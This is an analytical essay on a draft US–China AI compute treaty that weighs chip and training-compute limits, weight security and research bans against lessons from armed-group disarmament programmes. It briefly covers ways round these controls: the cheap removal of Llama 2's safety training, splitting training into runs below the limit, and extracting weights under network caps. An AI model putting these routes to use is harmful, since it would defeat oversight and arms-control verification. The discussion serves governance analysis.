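A model is useless without chips, but running one takes only a few. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single H100, and DeepSeek-R1 needs the memory of about nine H100s. A group with 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could run either model without telling anyone. The chip rules would limit how many copies a group could run. Sixteen chips hold one copy of DeepSeek-R1, while 100,000 could hold about 11,000 copies, enough for a very large research project or cyberattack.

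Improving a model takes more computation, and here the draft sets a separate limit. It treats any training of a model that existed before the treaty as further training, even if the developer starts again from an early version. The limits and the time needed at full speed are:

| Further training of an older model | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 2.8 hours |
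| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs permission | Up to 73 days | Up to 28 hours |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days | More than 28 hours |

Even at 40 percent of full speed, 16 unmonitored chips would reach the banned level of compute in six months. The ban would therefore only delay a patient violator, though it would stop a law-abiding company.

The limit is about 2.5 percent of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, but further training can improve a model a great deal with little computation. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its earlier model V3 into R1, which reasons through problems step by step, at about $294,000. At the $2 per chip-hour it assumed, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Chips run well below full speed in this kind of training, and at a fifth of full speed the total would be about 10^23 FLOP. The limit might therefore have stopped this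 training or only just allowed it. Anyone repeating the work with more efficient methods could stay below the limit.

Some dangerous changes to a model need far less compute. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy less than 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the amount the draft would let people use freely. The 10^23 limit addresses the growth of general ability but does little against someone who wants an existing model to help with a crime.

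The draft also sets its limits for each training run, so a company could improve a model in 50 successive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each starting from the previous run's weights, and never need permission. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all further training of the same model together, but inspectors would then need to trace where each set of weights came from.

### Keeping new weights in

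Unreleased weights are easier to control because few people have access to them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could not take storage devices or data from a training site. Tests of finished models would take place at the technical body's own facilities or in monitored data centres, and governments would not get access to models they had not trained. The technical body could still ask for copies of models in training, so its computers would become an attractive target for spies from both sides.

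Ordinary security matters as much as inspection. Developers can encrypt weights, keep fewer copies, require two people to approve access, and limit how fast data leaves the building. Under the network limit described in the Northern Ireland section, a group of 128 chips can send out 400 kilobytes a second, so a thief would need about 20 days to extract DeepSeek-R1. If 100 groups each held a copy and the thief could take a different part from each, the theft would take about five hours, so the limit should apply to the whole site.

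Governments could also control when developers publish weights. Publication can't be undone, so it makes sense to test a model for dangerous abilities first, including how it behaves once its safety training is removed. As a first step, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for open models that might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

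Restricting the publication of model weights would hurt researchers who use them to study how models work, companies that run them to avoid sending data abroad, and countries without a leading developer, which would then depend on American or Chinese firms. Restrictions would also accomplish less after a strict cap took effect, since new models trained below 10^24 FLOP would be weaker than many already public unless methods improved. They matter most in the years before a cap, or under one as high as 10^27 FLOP.

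### Restricting research

Better methods for using old model weights become more dangerous if anyone can keep those weights. The draft's ban on research into cheaper or more capable general-purpose AI is partly a response to this risk. It would divide this research into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, publish, teach or host. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. National agencies would punish violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

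Scher and colleagues think that tracking the most important AI researchers is feasible because there are few of them. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that frontier development depends on a few hundred. An agency could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Large secret projects would need many researchers and chips, which intelligence agencies could look for, but small projects would not.

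Past attempts to restrict information have had mixed results. Since 1946 American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is constitutional. Until 1996, American export rules also classed strong encryption software as a weapon. Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around the rules by printing its source code as a book, which people abroad could legally buy and scan.

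Printing 671 billion weights would be useless, but a new training method may fit in a few pages. In the United States, a ban on publishing such pages would face a serious free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The ban on teaching would be worse for scientists, because it might be unclear whether a university course on efficient training was allowed, and officials could later change what the ban covers. Safety researchers also object that the rule could block work the treaty is meant to leave time for. For example, training models on human judgements of their answers began partly as safety research and also made chatbots far more useful.

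Scientists sometimes accept limits on their work, which could make a ban easier to enforce. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. But those limits covered only a few kinds of experiment, and most of the biologists accepted the reasons for them. AI researchers disagree about the danger, and many would see the treaty as a ban on their profession.

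AI models now do research too, a problem that did not arise with the Soviet weapons laboratories. An open model can explain published training methods and write the code for new experiments. Each copy therefore contains some of the know-how that a research ban tries to contain, and job programs for scientists cannot address that. A ban would probably slow progress by removing funding, publication and large experiments. Some discoveries could still happen, so the limits on computation would need to leave a margin for them.

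### Work for displaced AI researchers

Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre as a precedent for keeping researchers in peaceful work. They also cite the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as evidence that a state can pay experts to serve its interests. But the Soviet Union took German engineers too, and states could compete for displaced AI researchers in the same way unless they agree on who may hire them.

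Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost a manageable $5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. But money may have less influence than it had in Russia, where the centre could pay five times the average wage to people whose institutes sometimes paid them nothing. Leading AI researchers are already rich, own shares that a cap could make worthless, and often believe their work will do enormous good. The survey of Russian scientists does not show how such people would respond to a stipend.

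Interesting work might persuade more of the developers. Many could move to medical AI, robotics or safety research. Others could become inspectors for the treaty, which would need people who understand large training runs. That would give them a reason to want the agreement to last, though they should not inspect their old employers. A fund should pay individuals directly so that it does not keep a banned laboratory running, and should check their past work against company records, which the American programmes in Russia could not do.

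The payments should be regular, like the Moscow centre's, and cover enough of the year that researchers don't need a second employer whom nobody monitors. The experience in Iraq suggests governments should have the fund ready before the ban takes effect and use it to pay even the most senior people, including those they blame for the race.

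## The cases compared, with the evidence from larger studies

Iraq is the most extreme of the seven post-conflict cases. The American occupation dismissed the Iraqi army without an agreement, a count or any inspectors, whereas the other six cases all involved some form of negotiated disarmament. The efforts in Turkey, Lebanon and Gaza are too unfinished to compare.

| Case | Stocks known beforehand? | Who verified | Matched steps | What the armed group got | Response to breaches | Outcome |
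|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, 1992–93 | Only from the FMLN's own list | UN observers | Planned, but the government fell behind | Land, legal status as a party | Deadline for a second list, threat to the party's legal status | War did not resume |
| Northern Ireland, 1997–2010 | Confidential estimates, as ranges | Independent commission, plus two clergymen at the IRA's last act | Loosely, through political talks | Legal protection, a share in government | Commissioners asked about retained guns and accepted the IRA's denial | IRA disarmed five years late, peace held |
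| Liberia, 2003–04 | Barely; planners guessed 38,000 fighters | UN mission of up to 15,000 troops | No | $300 each, training | Tighter rules after riots and double claims | 103,000 enrolled, war did not resume |
| Colombia, 2016–17 | UN registered the weapons in the camps first | UN, with joint ceasefire teams | Three instalments, by the FARC only | Monthly allowance, reintegration help | Joint teams investigated incidents | Most of the FARC stayed disarmed, other groups grew |
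| Aceh, 2005 | No; the parties agreed on 840 weapons | About 240 unarmed foreign monitors | Four rounds | Amnesty, self-government, oil and gas revenue | Head of the mission ruled on disputed weapons | Peace held |
| Angola, 1991–98 | Only roughly | UN observers, later up to 7,000 troops | On paper | Posts in the army and government | Little for years, then sanctions | War resumed twice, the army won in 2002 |
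| Iraq, 2003 | Nobody counted | Nobody | No | One month's pay, later stipends | No agreement to breach | Insurgency |

### Patterns and exceptions

None of the factors compared here separates the successes from the failures on its own. In El Salvador, Liberia and Aceh, inspectors had no reliable count of the weapons beforehand, yet war did not resume in any of the three. Disarmament succeeded with cash payments in Liberia and without them for the IRA. Only Aceh cleanly completed an exchange in which each side's steps matched the other's. Colombia and Liberia managed without one, so matching seems useful but not necessary.

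The peaceful cases share an imbalance of power, which the table leaves out. In El Salvador, Northern Ireland, Colombia and Aceh, the government kept an army much stronger than the group that disarmed, so a rebel group that cheated could not expect to win. In Liberia, foreign troops were the stronger force. In Angola, both armies could still hope to win, and both kept preparing to do so. This is discouraging for a compute cap between the United States and China, since neither can count on staying ahead.

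The groups that stayed disarmed also had political prospects to lose if they returned to war. The FMLN wanted to stand in elections, Sinn Féin wanted to govern, and GAM's leaders were about to run a province. UNITA in Angola was offered posts and legal status too, but its leader had diamond money and an army in reserve, and the group did not stay disarmed. A political offer probably works only when a group expects to do worse by going back to war.

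Only El Salvador and Angola had large-scale cheating that everyone eventually acknowledged. In El Salvador the UN reacted within weeks and threatened what the FMLN most wanted, while in Angola it let violations pass for years. The FMLN was also much weaker than UNITA, so the quick response may not explain why the outcomes differed.

The table covers seven cases, and there are at least as many possible explanations, several of which fit equally well. The cases are also famous ones, not a random sample. Studies of more wars and more fighters can test some of the patterns.

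### Guarantors in civil-war settlements

The best-known test of outside guarantees is Walter's study of the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted talks only if both sides could still fight, met face to face and seemed to be negotiating in good faith. A settlement counted as a success only if it ended the war for at least five years. Walter reports in *Designing Transitions from Civil War* that, of the 17 wars with such talks, eight ended in a lasting settlement and nine returned to war.

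In seven of those nine wars, the parties signed a peace treaty that broke down within a year. The parties therefore reached a deal in 15 of the 17 wars, but only about half of the deals lasted. This supports Walter's argument that the dangerous part comes after the signing.

Walter graded guarantees by how much the third party committed. A weak guarantee was a public promise to intervene if the treaty failed. A moderate one required at least 500 soldiers in the country before the parties began to carry out the treaty, and a strong one required at least 10,000. In her 1997 study, Walter found that talks always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the treaty. In her later book, which covers wars up to 1992, she makes the weaker claim that combatants rarely resolve a civil war without active outside intervention.

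None of the seven cases in the table is in her original data, so they are a small new test of her scale. The results are mixed. Liberia had a strong guarantee and stayed at peace. Angola's first agreement had 350 unarmed observers and failed, as she would predict. But Angola's second agreement also failed, even though it had up to 7,000 troops, enough for a moderate guarantee. El Salvador, Northern Ireland, Colombia and Aceh had observers or commissioners instead of an enforcing army, and their agreements held.

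Angola's second failure fits her theory better than it fits her scale, which counts soldiers and does not measure whether a guarantor is willing to use force. She argues that this willingness is necessary, and the UN in Angola was not even willing to publicise violations.

The four successes without an enforcer are harder to reconcile with Walter's theory, which describes a country with no legitimate government, where both sides have to give up their armies. In these four cases the state survived and only the rebels disarmed, so the rebels took nearly all the risk. They seem to have accepted that risk because politics and foreign pressure made a government attack unlikely. That protection was incomplete, as the killings of former FARC members show.

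It is also still unclear whether outsiders simply guarantee the easiest settlements, because when Dwyer examined the question in 2017, nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about. Other research still tends to support Walter. In *Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration Programs*, Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis (2010) cite work by Michael Doyle and Sambanis, which found that UN missions with broad mandates substantially raise the chance that peace will last. They also cite a link between power-sharing and lasting settlements, but warn that it is difficult to show causation.

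### What surveys of former fighters found

Most of the evidence about DDR comes from interviews with former fighters. In Sierra Leone, Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed more than 1,000 of them after the civil war ended in 2002. They compared people who had joined or completed the UN-backed programme with similar people who had not. Their estimates of the programme's effect on work, income and political attitudes all centred on zero. They noted that finding no evidence of an effect does not prove there was none.

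One reason for their caution was that about 90 percent of fighters had enrolled, and the few who stayed out were probably unusual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most former fighters would earn $50 a month without help, but one in ten has a relative with a business and would earn $60. The programme adds $10 a month, and the well-connected fighters skip it because they do not need it. Everyone then earns $60, so a comparison of participants with non-participants shows no effect, even though the programme raised participants' earnings.

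Researchers can match people by age, schooling and rank, but not by advantages that nobody recorded. A similar survey in Liberia found that people who had completed the programme were more likely to have a way of earning a living, but not more likely to earn above the poverty line.

In Burundi, a contract dispute gave researchers a better comparison. After the civil war of 1993–2004, a programme backed by the World Bank gave former fighters cash allowances for 18 months, then a package worth up to 600,000 Burundian francs, about $1,200 in local purchasing power. Nearly everyone used the package to start a small business. In 2006 the programme hired three organisations to deliver the packages, one for each part of the country. One of them, Africare, had a dispute with the national DDR commission over its contract, for reasons unrelated to the fighters, and former fighters in its region waited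 about a year longer than the others.

Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii (2013), in *Reintegrating Rebels Into Civilian Life*, used the delay as a natural experiment, drawing on interviews from mid-2007 with 371 former rebels, 110 of them in Africare's region. Because the regions differed in other ways, the researchers compared each man in Africare's region with a similar man elsewhere, a method Samii's dissertation sets out in full. They matched the men on age, education, wealth before the war, rank, losses in their units and local violence, among other things. Only 63 to 75 of the 261 men in the other regions were similar enough to use.

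The programme reduced the share of former rebels living in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points, according to the published paper's abstract. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how many men the dispute affected. About 47 percent of the men registered in Africare's region had received their packages before the dispute began, so a simple comparison of regions understates the effect, and correcting for this may overstate it. Men in Africare's region were also 63 percent less likely to have skilled work.

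Men who received the package on time were no more satisfied with the peace accords than men who had to wait. They were 18 to 34 percentage points more likely to say that civilian life was better than fighting, but in a sample this small the difference could easily be chance. Gilligan and colleagues concluded that economic gains had not led to political or social reintegration. A possible reason is that the largest former rebel group had won 59 percent of the seats in the national assembly in the 2005 elections, so many of its fighters already had reason to be satisfied with the peace.

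The Burundi study covers only the short term and relies on self-reports. It also measures the effect of the package but not of the allowances, which men in every region received. Still, its findings resemble those of Blattman and Annan in Liberia, where help with farming changed how men spent their time more than what they thought. That could be enough for a treaty on AI chips, because owners would need to follow its rules but not approve of them.

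In the 2025 evidence review from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, Morel and Lulseged report that the Sierra Leone programme did little for fighters who were well educated, senior or ideologically committed. These fighters most resemble leading AI researchers, which is another reason to doubt that stipends alone would win the researchers over. The comparison is loose, since the programme offered training and modest sums to people in a very poor country.

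Their other warning comes from Aceh, where a scheme gave grants to villages that had suffered in the war. People in participating villages became less willing to accept former fighters, perhaps because the fighters took money meant for civilians or because the grants gave villagers the confidence to refuse the fighters' demands. Villages were not chosen by lottery, so this evidence is weak too. But a chip fund that compensated companies but not the towns, workers and customers who depended on them could cause similar resentment.

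### What the cross-country data can show

Studies of individuals cannot settle whether DDR prevents wars. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis found that DDR programmes had accompanied 51 civil wars active between 1979 and 2006, but that no study had isolated their effect on peace. Many evaluators credited a programme with the peace because it had run and fighting had not resumed. Some of their advice was close to common sense, such as that programmes work better when all parties are committed.

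The Folke Bernadotte Academy, a Swedish government agency, has since compiled data on programmes from 1953 to 2020. Its *Reintegration Around the World* notes that more than half of all civil wars between 1945 and 2009 were followed by another war, but still finds little evidence on whether DDR reduces the risk of another war.

Part of the difficulty is that there are too few wars to study. Suppose half of countries without a programme return to war, and a good programme cuts that to 35 percent, a large benefit. Even if donors assigned programmes by lottery, researchers would need about 170 wars with a programme and 170 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The data cover only 51 wars, and donors did not assign programmes by lottery.

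The agreements offer little to compare. In *Negotiating disarmament and demobilisation in peace processes*, Muggah and Rieger (2012) examined 37 comprehensive peace agreements and found explicit terms on disarmament, demobilisation or reintegration in 22, three of which left out disarmament. None gave the subject more than about a page, and negotiators often postponed it to the end of the talks or kept the wording vague. The word "disarmament" nearly derailed the Bonn talks on Afghanistan and the talks in Nepal because it sounded like surrender.

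These findings make it hard to test whether precise terms work better than vague ones. Few agreements set a fixed number of weapons and fixed dates, as Aceh's did, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed than any of these agreements. Its detail may prevent later arguments, or it may give negotiators more reasons not to sign, and we can't tell which from the peace agreements. They do suggest choosing neutral words, and "registration" will probably be easier to accept than "disarmament".

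### Why DDR is hard to evaluate

Governments rarely assign DDR at random and usually offer it to every eligible fighter, which leaves no comparable group who weren't offered it. They also tend to start full programmes where the UN's preconditions hold, including a peace agreement and willing parties, so those countries may be more likely to stay at peace even without the programme. Elsewhere, the UN works in places so violent that even a useful programme will look like a failure.

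Programmes also affect each other. Human Rights Watch interviewed West African fighters who had been eligible for one to three programmes in Liberia and Sierra Leone. When some of those men later fought again, it was hard to say which programme had failed. Weapons crossed the same borders, so one country may have collected fewer than hoped partly because a neighbouring country offered more for them.

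Researchers measure reintegration much more often than disarmament. Interviewers can ask former fighters about their jobs, but those who kept weapons have good reason to lie about them. The review by Morel and Lulseged concentrates on reintegration, and most of its evidence comes from poor countries in conflicts without deep ideological divisions. Research on people leaving violent extremist groups is also limited. *Preventing/Countering Violent Extremism Systematic Mixed Methods Review* (Baumgardner-Zuzik, DeYoung and colleagues, 2024) sorted the studies into seven approaches and found only one randomised trial among them.

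The number of weapons collected is easy to report, but it is a poor measure of peace. Comparing weapons with people shows how poor:

| Case | Weapons collected | People | Weapons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 8,994 | 6,803 | 1.3 |
| El Salvador | 10,230 | About 8,000 | 1.3 |
| Aceh | 840 | 3,000 | 0.28 |
| Liberia | 27,804 | 102,193 | 0.27 |

The first two programmes collected more than four times as many weapons per person as the other two, but all four agreements held. Liberia's figure is low partly because so many civilians enrolled. Even if only 60,000 of the people enrolled were fighters, as one official guessed, the figure would still be under 0.5 weapons per fighter.

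A high count of collected weapons can also be misleading, because people hand in the weapons they value least. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis cite American research suggesting that voluntary gun buybacks did not reduce crime, partly because criminals could sell obsolete guns and buy better ones, though they note that DDR programmes differ from ordinary buybacks. Destroying weapons may also have benefits that a count doesn't measure. In Mali in 1996, a public bonfire of 3,000 weapons marked the official end of a Tuareg rebellion, and other countries copied the ceremony.

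Unlike DDR officials, chip inspectors could test their methods directly. Two governments could each hide 20 small practice clusters on their own territory and see how many the other's inspectors found. If one side's inspectors found 14, their true success rate against that kind of hiding would probably lie between 46 and 88 percent. That range is wide, but nobody has an equivalent figure for rifles. The exercise would overstate the inspectors' success, since a government would keep its best hiding methods to itself, though the inspectors might also hold back their best detection methods.

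### Where chips and great powers differ from rifles and rebels

We can learn more from the DDR record about how distrustful parties count, hide and bargain than about what inspectors can detect, which depends on the hardware. Six differences matter most, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

**Keeping even a small share of chips can allow great harm.** A state that keeps a tenth of its chips can still finish the same training run by running it for ten times as long, whereas a group that keeps a tenth of its rifles can arm only a tenth of its fighters against an army.

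This badly weakens the most reassuring lesson in the table, that peace can survive a good deal of cheating. It strengthens El Salvador's lesson that inspectors should not rely on the owner's list. A single hidden copy of a model's weights is enough to defeat controls on them.

In the cases that stayed peaceful, both sides ended up in one political system, where former rebels could hope to win office. The United States and China share no government and have nothing comparable to offer each other, so lessons about political inclusion and national DDR commissions apply poorly to compute caps between them.

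But the commitment problem is also milder between separate governments, because states keep their armies. Walter adds that they can use allies, trade, side payments and the threat of retaliation to hold each other to a deal. Matched steps should work better under those conditions than they did for GAM, whose sawn-up rifles could not be reassembled. This advantage shrinks if a lead in AI would be decisive.

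Colombia's armed groups could replace the guns they lost, and Liberia's UN mission could trace only a few arms shipments. A few companies make the AI chips, so inspectors could trace most of them from the factory. That makes Colombia's rearmament a less worrying precedent, though tracing gets harder as China makes more of its own chips.

**Chips are valuable in civilian life.** The UN prefers to destroy collected rifles because they have little peaceful use. Destroying AI chips would end their civilian uses, so the case for destroying them is weaker and cantonment is the better model.

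Giving up chips is also a more convincing signal than giving up weapons, because chips are worth far more. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis note that disarmament is thought to test the parties' commitment to peace. At the Liberian price of up to $50 each, the 3,000 weapons burned in Mali would have cost at most $150,000 to replace, whereas 3,000 H100s at $31,250 each would cost about $94 million. A government that publicly scrapped that many chips would show that it was willing to bear a real cost. But a government with a large hidden stock could also afford to do this, so the signal would not replace inspections.

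**Private companies own most of the chips.** Rebel commanders controlled both the weapons and the list of weapons. Companies keep purchase records, pay taxes, report to investors and employ people who change jobs, so they would find it harder to keep a false list of chips consistent. Each company also answers to a government with police and courts. Within one country, collecting chips would look more like Australia's compulsory gun buyback than Liberia's voluntary programme.

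Liberia's lessons about money apply more strongly to privately owned chips, because firms will study the payment rules more carefully than any fighter did. The survey evidence is less relevant to firms because it describes poor men choosing between jobs. Company records also can't account for every chip, since armies and intelligence agencies own chips too and can classify their purchases. Inspectors should expect the private part of a declaration to be more reliable than the state's part.

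Chips go out of date quickly. A rifle hidden in 1990 may still fire today, so weapons inspectors can never quite finish searching. If each year's best chips were 40 percent faster than the last year's (a rate invented for illustration), chips stored for five years would have less than a fifth of the speed of new ones. A state that wanted a useful reserve would have to keep replacing old chips with newly made ones, which are the chips inspectors have the best records of. By this reasoning, an agreement that starts with many undeclared chips could become safer over time.

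Better training methods would offset some of this, and the draft treaty's ban on research into better AI chips would keep hidden chips competitive. If negotiators adopt that ban, the search for old chips would have to continue, much as disarmament officials keep looking for old rifles.
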